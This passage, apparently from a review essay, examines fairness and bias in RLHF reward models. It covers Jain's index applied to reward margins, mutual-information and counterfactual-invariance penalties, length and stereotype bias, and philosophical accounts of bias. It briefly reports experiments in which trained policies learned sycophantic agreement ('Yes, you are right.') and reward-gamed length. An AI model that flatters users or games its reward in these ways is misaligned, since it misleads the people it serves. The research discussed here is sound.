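| (1, −1) | Ranked one correctly and one wrongly | 0 | 0.81 |
| (−1, −1) | Ranked both wrongly, by the same distance | 1 | 1.31 |

On the fairness term, a model that gets both pairs wrong scores the same as one that gets both right, and better than one that gets only one right. The utility term lets the full objective distinguish the first row from the last. But from the third row to the fourth, the fairness term improves even though the model gets worse.

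Jain and colleagues did not intend this use. They require every amount to be zero or more, and note that an extension to negative amounts was still under investigation. This restriction matters little in their applications, where users cannot receive less than nothing, but margins are often negative. The ordinary reward model in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with the raters on 73.8% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, so about a quarter of its margins were negative. The formula is then undefined for some values of $\tau$. At 0.5, one of the values the researchers tried, it takes the square root of each share, and a negative share has no real square root.

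The second row shows a different problem, which arises even when all the margins are positive. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1 means that raters pick the preferred answer 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means they pick it 95% of the time. If those figures are accurate, the reward model has correctly learned that raters nearly all agreed on one choice but not on the other. Changing both margins to 2 would predict 88% for each, which would be wrong in both cases. Some unevenness reflects how much better one answer is than another. For example, the margin between warning against a lethal dose and recommending it should be larger than the margin between a tidy paragraph and a slightly clumsy one.

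Jain and colleagues do account for unequal claims. They divide the amount each consumer receives by the consumer's "right" to it before computing the index. If one consumer pays twice as much as another, the allocation counts as perfectly fair when the first gets two-thirds. The same method could work for rewards. If the two comparisons above should have margins of 3 and 1, dividing by those figures gives (1, 1) and an index of 1. But anyone who knows what the margins should be already knows the differences in the justified reward, and doesn't need an index to find errors in the learned one.

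### A method without a list of biases

The best argument for the proposal is practical. A method that reduced many biases at once, including those nobody had thought of, would be very useful. A developer can correct for length only after noticing that it is a problem, and no list drawn up in advance would have included goblins. Correcting one bias at a time is also risky because, as Lamparth and colleagues argue, removing a single bias can redirect training pressure onto another.

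The fairness function takes in a list of margins and treats them all alike, with no information about length, gender or any other feature. But it can still detect a bias, because a bias often makes margins uneven. Suppose the preferred answer should win by 1 in each of two comparisons, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of whichever answer is longer. If the preferred answer is longer in the first comparison and shorter in the second, the margins become 1.5 and 0.5, and Jain's index falls from 1 to 0.8. Training for evenness would push the model to drop the bonus for length, even though nobody specified length. The same would happen with a bonus for "goblin", or for "she" after "nurse", as long as the raters sometimes preferred the answer with the word and sometimes the one without it.

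Now suppose the raters liked padding and picked the longer answer both times. The margins are then 1.5 and 1.5, and the index returns to 1. If raters chose "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, and the reward model scores their choices higher by a margin of 1 each time, the stereotyped model also gets the highest possible fairness score. So the method may help when the reward model has learned a pattern that the raters' choices do not consistently support, but it does not help against a prejudice that the raters share, which many people would regard as the clearest case of unfairness.

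Without labels, the function also can't distinguish an uneven result that harms a social group from one that doesn't. In Jain and colleagues' example, the person handing out the 20 dollars selects the ten recipients by "age, sex, color, race, or any other discrimination criteria". The index is 0.10 in every case, and it would also be 0.10 if the ten were chosen by lottery. Jain and colleagues let the user choose what should be equal, and offer only a measure of how equal it is.

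Ouyang and colleagues recognise much of this. In a paragraph headed "Clarification of Fairness", they explain that "fairness" usually relates to social bias in discussions of language models, but that they use the word in a different sense, taken from the resource allocation literature. Yet the same paragraph includes gender bias among the cases the framework covers, with the genders as recipients. Making the genders recipients in the formula would require labelling the comparisons by gender and adding up the margins for each, which the method doesn't do.

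### When one kind of prompt scores higher

The gap in scores between "helpful" and "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF poses a more basic problem, because the fairness function barely responds to it. The average margin was 0.87 for the helpfulness comparisons and 1.08 for the harmlessness ones. Jain's index for those two figures is 0.99, almost perfect, although the scores themselves differ by nearly 3 points. Averages hide the variation among individual comparisons, but the mismatch has a general cause. If a reward model lowers the scores of both answers to a prompt by 3, the margin stays the same, so the utility and fairness terms do too. The objective therefore cannot directly correct the score gap that the researchers use to introduce it.

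Rafailov and colleagues' result implies that such a shift does not change the ideal policy either. But the gap does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example if they generate many answers and train only on those that score above a fixed threshold. With the averages above and a threshold of −3, they would keep a typical rejected answer from the helpfulness part and discard a typical preferred answer from the harmlessness part. The resulting data would contain little about avoiding harm. Ouyang and colleagues mention this sort of selection as one place where the gap causes trouble, and they are right about this case. If developers instead keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, the gap makes no difference.

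It is also unclear what the right gap between domains would be. The researchers accept that absolute scores from different domains generally can't be compared, but they still want the score distributions to match. Matching them is a sensible convention for anyone who has to apply a single threshold. It is harder to see why a mismatch is unfair, because the comparisons used to train the model contain no information about how scores for different prompts should relate.

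### What the trained models did

The fairness terms had almost no effect on the reward models' accuracy. On RewardBench, the ordinary model averaged 78.11%, the FR model 78.38% and the FC model 77.50%. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 73.81%, 73.55% and 73.96%. Ouyang and colleagues see this as a good trade-off, with fairer scores achieved without hurting performance. However, the FC model fell from 57.02% to 53.29% on RewardBench's harder chat questions, though gains elsewhere offset some of that loss.

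In the researchers' plots, both new models give "helpful" and "harmless" answers more similar scores than the ordinary model does, and they do the same for answers under 50 tokens and answers of 300 or more. Neither part of the objective responds to a uniform shift, so the closer match between the categories must be a by-product of training. This effect may be dependable, but the paper doesn't explain how it arises. Matching scores for short and long answers is also not obviously the right target, since some questions need more detail than others.

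The researchers also let each reward model select the best of up to 64 answers that a policy had written to the same prompt. The fair models selected better answers and needed fewer candidates to reach a given quality. This result is encouraging. All the candidates answered the same prompt, so the fair models must have ranked them differently, which a smaller gap between categories can't explain.

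The largest gains came from applying the fairness terms to direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training a policy without a separate reward model. The researchers used AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges whether a policy's answer is better than a reference answer. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. For comparison, they included R-DPO, which adds a correction specifically for length. The table gives win rates in per cent for two base models.

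| Training method | Llama 3, length-controlled | Llama 3, raw | Qwen 2.5, length-controlled | Qwen 2.5, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.71 | 14.23 | 18.93 | 13.18 |
| R-DPO | 20.87 | 11.16 | 19.95 | 10.15 |
| DPO with FR | 20.48 | 15.74 | 21.05 | 15.25 |
| DPO with FC | 21.10 | 16.96 | 19.72 | 14.53 |

Both fairness terms improve on plain DPO in every column. Their length-controlled results are close to R-DPO's. The FC version leads by 0.23 points on Llama 3 and trails by the same amount on Qwen 2.5, while the FR version is slightly behind on one and about a point ahead on the other. Matching a specialised correction without using explicit information about length is still an achievement. The larger lead over R-DPO in the raw columns is harder to interpret, because raw scores don't correct for the judge's preference for long answers. But the fair policies scored better than plain DPO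 while writing shorter answers, so length can't account for that lead.

It is unclear whether fairness caused the improvement. The researchers tried five values of $\tau$ between −5 and 10 on Llama 3, and all gave a length-controlled win rate between 19.72 and 20.48. They attribute this stability to the three properties that all the functions share. Yet measures of fairness can disagree widely about the same allocation. Lan's encyclopedia entry *Fairness* (2019) compares the amounts (1, 2, 3) with (1, 10, 100). The first allocation is 33 times as fair by the ratio of the smallest share to the largest, but only about twice as fair by Jain's index. If the choice between such functions hardly affects the result, the benefit may come from a cruder effect they share, which is to discourage a few comparisons from having far larger margins than the rest. That could keep the policy from fitting some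 of its training data too closely. Testing a plain penalty on large margins would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't include one in their comparison.

The evidence on social bias is much weaker. It consists of plots of the scores each reward model gave to the sentences in CrowS-Pairs, the collection in which Blodgett and colleagues found so few sound items. The ordinary model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher than the less stereotypical ones, and the score distributions for the two groups are closer together for the fair models. Ouyang and colleagues call this "a simple validation".

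Even with a perfect collection of sentences, overlapping distributions would not prove that a model had stopped preferring stereotypes. For example, the stereotypical sentences in four pairs could score 2, 3, 4 and 1, while their counterparts score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two distributions are identical, yet the stereotypical sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs. Counting how often the stereotypical sentence scores higher than its counterpart would avoid this problem.

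### Fairness with labels

Other researchers have kept the word "fairness" but specified the categories that it applies to. *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, a proposal for a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, recommends reducing the mutual information between a reward model's scores and a set of sensitive categories. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a score $R$ and a category $C$, it is

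$$I(R;C) = \sum_{r,c} p(r,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(r,c)}{p(r)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose half the answers belong to category A and half to category B, and each score is either high or low. If every A answer scores high and every B answer scores low, the score completely determines the category, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If 80% of A answers and 20% of B answers score high, it is about 0.28 bits. If the same share of answers scores high in both categories, it is zero. The proposal uses adversarial training to pursue this goal. Typically, one model learns to predict the category from the score, while the reward model learns to produce scores that make the prediction fail.

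Unlike Jain's index on margins, this measure detects a gap between "helpful" and "harmless" scores. The proposal's reported results are near-neutral on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and they show a smaller disparity on HH-RLHF after policy training and improved fairness across 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. However, someone has to choose the categories, so the method no longer works without a list.

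The proposal relies on expert-defined categories of harm, and choosing them badly could do damage. If one category contains insults and another contains instructions for violence, a good reward model should probably score the second lower because it is more harmful. The scores would then provide information about the category, and removing that link would make them worse. If the category depends only on the prompt, however, a developer could remove a difference in average scores by adding a constant to every score in one category, without changing the ideal policy.

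The word "fairness" does not seem essential to this method either. *GUARD*, whose abstract describes the same technique and nearly the same results, calls minimising mutual information a "reliability objective". *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) minimises the mutual information between a reward model's outputs and biased attributes such as length, and calls the fault inductive bias. The same kind of calculation applies whether the attribute is length or a sensitive category.

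In some methods the recipients are people. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) divides the data into groups by sensitive attributes. It treats each comparison as a decision that the reward model gets right or wrong, and requires a chosen statistic to be about equal across the groups. A reward model that predicted one group's preferences well and another's badly could violate this requirement, even if all its margins were the same size.

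*APPA* (2026) comes closer to allocation in the everyday sense. It trains one policy for several groups with different preferences, so a change that suits one group may disappoint another. Averaging the groups' rewards can hide one group's low reward, while training only for the worst-off group ignores the rewards of all the others. *APPA* instead gives every group some weight and increases the weight of those the policy has served poorly. On one dataset its fairness index ends at 0.999 or higher, so the groups receive almost equal rewards. The index doesn't show whether those rewards are high, but a low reward for any group would still mean that the policy had failed to meet the preferences of the people in it.

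## Can every reward bias be described as a spurious correlation?

The allocation proposal treats length bias and gender bias as uneven shares of a resource. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to spurious correlations. In this view, a reward model that favours long answers, flattery or one demographic group has learned to respond to a feature that should not affect the reward. The paper also includes concept bias, in which a model learns, for example, that any restaurant review mentioning food is positive.

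Their remedy is to make the reward model ignore the feature. They take their definition of ignoring from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who studied text classifiers. Let $Z$ be the feature, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A reward $r$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

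$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

If the feature is the pronoun in the nurse sentence, the sentence must get the same score with "she" as with "he". If the feature is length, padding must not change the score.

We can test whether a pronoun affects the reward by swapping one word. Length is harder to test because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to produce the answer of length 50 that corresponds to a given answer of length 100. Instead, they compare the scores of the long answers in the data with the scores of the short ones, and penalise the reward model if the two sets of scores differ. This is much easier to compute, but it imposes a different condition from the swap test, and that condition can be the wrong one for length.

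### Parity and equalized odds

Research on algorithmic fairness offers two conditions of this kind. Demographic parity requires the score $R$ to be statistically independent of the feature, so that scores have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. Equalized odds requires this only among cases with the same true outcome, which here means answers of the same quality $Q$:

$$R \perp Z \;\;\text{(demographic parity)} \qquad\qquad R \perp Z \mid Q \;\;\text{(equalized odds)}$$

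Suppose a dataset contains 100 long answers, of which 70 are good, and 100 short answers, of which 30 are good. A perfect reward model gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0. Long answers then average 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so the model violates demographic parity even though every score is correct. To satisfy parity with scores of 0 and 1, it would have to score at least 40 of the 200 answers incorrectly, for example by giving 0 to 20 good long answers and 1 to 20 bad short ones.

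The perfect model does satisfy equalized odds, because good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, whether long or short. A model that added 0.2 to every long answer would violate it, since good long answers would score 1.2 and good short ones 1.

Now suppose the feature is a pronoun, and half the sentences with "she" and half the sentences with "he" are good. The perfect model gives each group an average reward of 0.5, which satisfies both equalized odds and parity. In general, if a feature is unrelated to quality, any reward that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies parity. A developer therefore has to choose between the two conditions more carefully when removing a preference for long answers than when removing a preference for a pronoun.

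Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies either demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on how the data arose. It satisfies demographic parity if the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some common cause links the feature to the label. It satisfies equalized odds if the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review. In one of their experiments with Amazon reviews, enforcing the wrong condition, demographic parity, on data in which the label caused the text made the classifier more sensitive to the feature that should not have affected its predictions.

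However, neither condition guarantees invariance. A preference for "she" after "nurse" can cancel out a preference for "he" after "engineer", as with the WinoGender totals. Both conditions then hold even though swapping the pronoun changes every score. To catch this stereotype, researchers would have to define the feature as the match between pronoun and occupation.

### Four biases, one penalty

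To compare sets of scores, Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure that is zero when two sets have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. They sort the answers into $M$ bins by the feature, such as bands of length, and add the discrepancies between bins to the usual loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

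Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The "unconditional" version compares all answers and so pushes towards demographic parity. The "conditional" version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. This is equalized odds with the rater's choice used as a proxy for quality, so, like the allocation method, it can miss a prejudice that the raters share.

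To test sycophancy, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred reply 80% of the time and the rejected reply the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies to 92.67% of the test questions. The unconditional penalty cut this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty cut it to 19.78%.

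The conditional version should work better here. Replies with the phrase are the better ones 80% of the time and replies without it only 20%, so parity would penalise accurate scores, as in the length example but with more extreme numbers. The researchers also placed the phrase according to which reply was preferred, so the label influenced the text, and Veitch and colleagues prescribe equalized odds for that case. But the experiment is a weak test of sycophancy because the user's suggestion in the published template is correct. The phrase is therefore true, and a policy that used it in 49 of 50 replies would not count as sycophantic.

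For length, Wang and colleagues trained about 60 policies per method with different settings and measured how often each beat the model it started from. Policies trained with either penalty generally did better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, most of which were trained with an explicit deduction for length. Strengthening the penalty also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. They present these results as curves and give no summary number.

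For the concept-bias experiments, the researchers filtered reviews so that, for example, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. Their bias measure is zero when mentioning a concept does not push the model towards either verdict. For price in Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias from 18.88 to 0.52, and accuracy on reviews that mention price rose from 71% to 99%. In film reviews that mention music, the same penalty reduced bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional penalty left more bias (9.52) but raised accuracy to 88%.

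To study discrimination, they selected 35,567 examples containing demographic words from HH-RLHF and defined 60 bins by age, gender and race. They then asked the trained policies to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions stated the person's age, race and gender, while others stated the age and used a name that suggested race and gender. The table shows how strongly each attribute affected the decisions, with lower numbers meaning less discrimination.

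| Questions and attribute | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stated, average | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| With a name: gender | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| With a name: race | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| With a name: age | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Overall average | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The unconditional penalty halves the overall average, but most of that improvement comes from age. The effect of race hardly changes, and the conditional penalty makes the effect of gender worse. The crude grouping may partly explain these results. The researchers' word lists put "gay" and "lesbian" under non-binary, "middle eastern" under white and "sophisticated" under middle age.

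One penalty can reduce four quite different biases, which is good evidence that they have something in common. But which version of the penalty works better depends on the bias and, for concept bias, also on the dataset.

### Writing the missing answers

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, address length bias by generating alternative answers, which the length penalty does not use. They had a language model rewrite answers to change either the length or the meaning while keeping the other fixed. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

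Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers trim A to the length of B without changing its content. If the model now prefers B, its original preference probably came from length. The researchers counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the model's choice, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). They had sampled only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so this figure does not estimate the rate in preference data generally.

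They then retrained reward models on the trimmed pairs, with B as the winner, and added pairs of an answer and a worse version of it of the same length. They tested the models on human comparisons in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with those people 24.9% of the time, and the fully retrained one 49.3%, which is about chance. The average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also about chance. Retraining removed most of a strong length bias, but there is little sign that the model learned to judge content instead.

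The policy trained on its scores did better than this would suggest. In a comparison that adjusts for length, it beat a larger model 37.2% of the time, up from 19.0% with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the gain, since a policy trained with an earlier length correction wrote even shorter answers and won only 12.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues do not explain how a reward model so close to chance produced this gain.

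Their method assumes, as they acknowledge, that content and length can be separated cleanly. Veitch and colleagues describe a case where a similar assumption fails. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore this extra detail, even if the detail is useful everywhere.

### Why fairness and robustness share tools

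Robustness research aims to keep a model accurate when circumstances change. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Fairness research usually starts from a principle of non-discrimination. But both fields try to control how a model depends on some feature, and they often arrive at the same conditions.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove one such link for software that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. They assume that the disease and the patient's sex both affect the image but not each other. If the software satisfies equalized odds, its average error stays the same however the correlation between sex and pneumonia changes. This is because the error is equal for men and women among patients with pneumonia, and also among healthy patients, so changing the proportion of women in either group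 makes no difference. Demographic parity does not guarantee this stability and can conflict with it. Makar and D'Amour also report that methods designed for robustness often enforce equalized odds better than methods designed to enforce it directly.

Training for the worst-off group is another shared tool. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups $g$ and choose the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the largest average loss $\ell$ in any group:

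$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Each group combines a label with a value of the misleading feature. For reward models, the groups could be good long answers, good short ones, bad long ones and bad short ones. A model that relies on length does badly on good short answers and bad long ones, so training would concentrate on those. Unlike equalized odds, this doesn't require equal scores, but it similarly penalizes reliance on length.

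Sagawa and colleagues applied the method to spurious correlations involving a background, a gender and a set of words. It also needed unusually strong measures against overfitting; without them, it barely helped on two of the three tasks.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, new method | Average accuracy, standard and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0%, 93.5% |
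| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9%, 92.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | Words such as "never" | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8%, 81.4% |

Later work continued to connect the two fields. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a single invariance principle for both fairness and performance under new conditions.

### Choosing what to ignore

None of these methods can determine which features should be irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the "true" causality their model learns is what the user believes to be true. If a developer chose correctness as the irrelevant feature, the same penalty would push the reward model to ignore whether answers are correct.

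In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) do not use labels for the misleading feature. They train an ordinary model, look for the division of the training data across which it is most inconsistent, and then train a second model to be consistent across that division. On the bird photographs, this improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over standard training. But the division depends on which features the first model relied on, and the method is most reliable when that model relied on the misleading one. Someone still has to know that a bird's background, unlike its beak, is a misleading feature.

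Researchers call correlations spurious for different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. More common reasons were that a correlation fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or is not one a person would use (18%), and some papers gave several of these. The reasons do not always apply together. In the celebrity photographs used for the hair-colour task, 95% of the blond people are women. Researchers call this link spurious because it involves gender, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

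Even when people agree on a feature, it may be hard to imagine changing it. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses for his risk of reoffending, and ask what it would mean for him to be White. He might have had White parents but grown up in the same neighbourhood, or his whole family history might have been different. Swapping "she" for "he" in a sentence about a nurse doesn't raise this difficulty.

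### Accurate stereotypes

The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. An accurate stereotype does not fit this definition. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so gender does predict occupation. Yet Bell and Wang argue that critics could rightly accuse an image generator of gender bias if it showed mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "CEO". They make a similar point about filters for abusive comments. Some minorities receive a lot of abuse, so mentions of them are correlated with abuse, but a filter that uses this correlation will remove innocent comments about them.

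Someone could defend the unification by saying that "spurious" means non-causal rather than non-predictive. Bright moonlight predicts a large tidal range because the moon's phase affects both, though the light doesn't move the water. Similarly, "she" might be the more likely pronoun after "nurse" without making the sentence any better. This is a good answer to the survey's definition, and it fits how Wang and colleagues set up the problem.

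A causal account still requires a judgment about what should count. If raters like stereotypes, a stereotype causes them to prefer an answer, just as useful detail does. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram even includes an arrow from the spurious feature straight to the human label. The researchers treat the stereotype's influence as a distortion and the detail's as legitimate because they have a view about what raters ought to respond to, and that view has to come from outside the diagram.

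The shared mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether length bias and stereotyping are the same kind of problem. An engineer might reply that this hardly matters, because once someone has chosen the feature and the condition, they can apply the same penalty to padding and pronouns without a theory of why either is wrong. Makar and D'Amour's results support this reply, since a method built for one purpose may work better for the other than the tools designed for it.

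The reply is right about how to remove a dependence, but engineers also have to decide which dependences to remove, and the choice can differ depending on whether the goal is robustness or fairness. A reward model that relies on length will make visible mistakes if long answers stop being better for new users, but an accurate stereotype may hold just as well among them. Anthis and Veitch prove that a fair model can also be the most accurate one in an unbiased population, but they assume that the link between the protected attribute and the outcome is purely spurious. If the attribute does help predict the outcome, ignoring it may reduce accuracy. An engineer who cares only about robustness then has no reason to remove the stereotype, and accuracy tests on new data would not reveal the problem.

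## What makes something a bias, and must a bias be wrong?

Ouyang and colleagues treat a reward model's faults as unfairness, and Wang and colleagues treat them as spurious correlations, but both groups call them biases. Statisticians also call some estimates biased, and sports fans call some referees biased. If the word means the same thing in all these cases, length bias and stereotype preference may both be examples of it.

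In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a general theory of what the examples share. In an excerpt published in Princeton Alumni Weekly, he traces the word to lawn bowling, a sport in which players roll balls towards a smaller target ball. Makers weighted one side of each ball with lead, and this "bias" made it curve. The weight was not a defect, because the curve was part of what made the game interesting.

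### One policy, three standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, also use "bias" neutrally, to mean any departure from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true figure for a population. A judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm, and an algorithm can be legally biased if it uses information that the law forbids it to use.

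Something can be biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another. Women hold 7.8% of aerospace engineering jobs and 97% of speech and language pathology jobs. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the right distribution would be and on how the actual one came about. Danks and London add that the low figure is more suspicious because women, unlike men, have a history of facing discrimination at work.

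The nurse example works in the same way. In the earlier calculation, raters picked "she" over "he" in 55% of comparisons, and the policy ended up writing "she" 88% of the time. Here is how that policy compares with three possible standards:

| Standard | How often it calls for "she" | Departure of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women among US nurses | 90% | 2 points too low |
| Raters' choices | 55% | 33 points too high |
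| Equal use of two pronouns that fit equally well | 50% | 38 points too high |

The policy is almost unbiased by the first standard and heavily biased by the third. It is the same policy in every row, so measuring it more precisely would not show which standard matters.

Sometimes a developer has to break one standard to meet another. Danks and London imagine an algorithm whose predictions will guide the allocation of healthcare. Because those decisions will affect the future population, an algorithm trained on accurate data could perpetuate an unjust situation. Its developers might therefore train it on data showing the distribution that ought to exist. They would deliberately make it statistically biased so that it is unbiased by the moral standard.

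Developers of reward models do something similar when they select comparisons to counter a preference for long answers, although the second standard here is quality rather than justice.

Danks and London also sort biases by where they enter a system, and length bias can enter at any of their five points:

- The training data may be skewed, for instance because raters liked padding.
- The algorithm may have the wrong focus, meaning that it uses information it should ignore. A reward model might rely on length although its raters were judging correctness.
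- The processing may itself favour some results, often because developers chose a method that gives up some neutrality for reliability.
- Developers may transfer the system to a setting it was not built for, such as using a reward model trained on long explanations to score replies to simple factual questions.
- Users may misinterpret the output, for example by comparing scores across prompts when training fixed only the differences within each prompt.

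A stereotype preference can enter at the same points. The list helps a developer find the source of a fault, but it doesn't separate faults that matter morally from those that don't. Danks and London accept this and conclude that an accusation of bias is "uninformative" until the accuser names the standard and explains why departing from it is objectionable.

### Systematic departures

Kelly defines bias more narrowly, as a "systematic departure" from a genuine norm or standard of correctness (quoted in Johnson 2024, *Varieties of Bias*). The norm can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe given the evidence). Kelly also distinguishes the pejorative sense of the word, used to criticise a judge as biased, from the neutral sense, used of a biased coin only to describe how it tends to land.

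A bias is systematic, so random error doesn't count as one. The decisions that flipped when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the batch size are noise, but Skywork-8B's persistent preference for "he" may be a bias. Even if chance in training determined the direction of that preference, the model now shows it consistently.

Both faults fit Kelly's definition. A length bias departs systematically from the norm that scores should reflect quality, and a stereotype preference departs from the norm that equally fitting sentences should get equal scores. Johnson reports that Kelly sees many biases as violations of a supposed "symmetry norm" of treating like cases alike. Kelly denies that we must always obey this norm. The donkey in the puzzle of Buridan's ass, for example, would starve between two identical bales of hay if it insisted on treating them alike.

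A rater who has to choose between two equally good answers is in the position of Buridan's donkey, which stands between two identical piles of hay. Picking at random would add only noise to the data. Always picking the longer answer, or the one that calls a nurse "she", would be a systematic departure from symmetry, and a reward model trained on many such picks would learn it.

The definition also explains why people who agree about the facts accuse each other of bias. Each side judges the other by the norm it accepts. OffsetBias-8B can therefore be a success by Ghazaryan and Dönmez's standard and biased by StereoSet's.

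### The even-handed referee

Some systematic errors don't seem to be biases. Johnson's example is a person who always pronounces the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". A harder case for Kelly is a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule. When a defender steps into an attacker's path and they collide, the defender has committed the foul, but this referee always calls it on the attacker. He makes the mistake equally often against both teams. He is biased by Kelly's definition because he departs systematically from the rules, yet most spectators would call him incompetent.

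Kelly's general defence, as Johnson explains, is that the definition is an "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that is more useful for theory. An explication may depart from ordinary speech in unusual cases, such as mispronouncing "Gödel". The defence works less well for the referee, because accusing a referee of bias is a very ordinary use of the word.

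A better answer is that the referee is biased between positions, though not between teams, because he favours defenders over attackers in every collision of this kind. The effects even out between the teams only because both attack and defend, and a team whose defenders often stepped into people's paths would benefit from his mistake.

Length bias resembles this referee. It affects everyone's questions and favours long answers over short ones, without favouring any person. Someone who thinks a bias must favour one party over another should therefore call it incompetence, but someone who thinks a bias need only favour one kind of thing over another should call it a bias. The second view fits the history of the word better, since a weighted bowl doesn't favour anybody either.

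But a system can be biased between parties even if its errors balance out overall. The errors of a reward model that matches pronouns to stereotyped jobs can balance out too, yet few people would call them merely a patterned mistake. The referee's case is persuasive because his error is unrelated to which teams are playing, whereas this model's errors depend on which gender it associates with which job.

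Misleading evidence raises another doubt about Kelly's definition. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong, but they followed the evidence they had, so it seems odd to call them biased. Similarly, a reward model that favors longer answers may fit its training data, if the longer answers there really were better more often. Whether it counts as biased then depends on the norm. It departs from the norm of giving accurate scores, but perhaps not from the norm of learning what the data supported.

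### Is there a neutral sense?

Kelly uses the neutral sense of "bias" to defend the definition against counterexamples and to reply to sceptics who doubt that we can know the external world is real. Kelly grants that we are biased against the sceptics' hypotheses, but holds that we can still know those hypotheses are false. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues that the distinction fails for both purposes and that we should be suspicious of the idea of a neutral sense. Kelly replied in the same journal symposium with *In Defense of Bias* (2025), which explains what neutral biases are and disputes Berker's suggestion that people misuse the word whenever they use it without evaluating anything.

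Ordinary examples favour Kelly. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, describes a coin bent to land more often on one side. Stage magicians use biased coins to delight their audiences. There is nothing wrong with the coin, but betting with it against people who assume it is fair would be wrong.

Machine learning has its own neutral sense of "bias". Johnson recounts how the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no algorithm can generalise from examples without an "inductive bias", an assumption that goes beyond the data. Human vision depends on such assumptions too. The visual system assumes that light comes from above, and this determines whether we see a shaded circle on a page as a bump or a hollow. Johnson and Antony argue that the evidence always fits many conclusions, and that the function of a bias is to systematically favour some of them.

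Reward models need biases of this kind. If the better answer were also the longer one in every training comparison, the data could not show whether to reward quality or length, so the result would depend on the model's design or earlier training. Either result would rest on an assumption that the data did not supply, but researchers would report a bias only if the model rewarded length.

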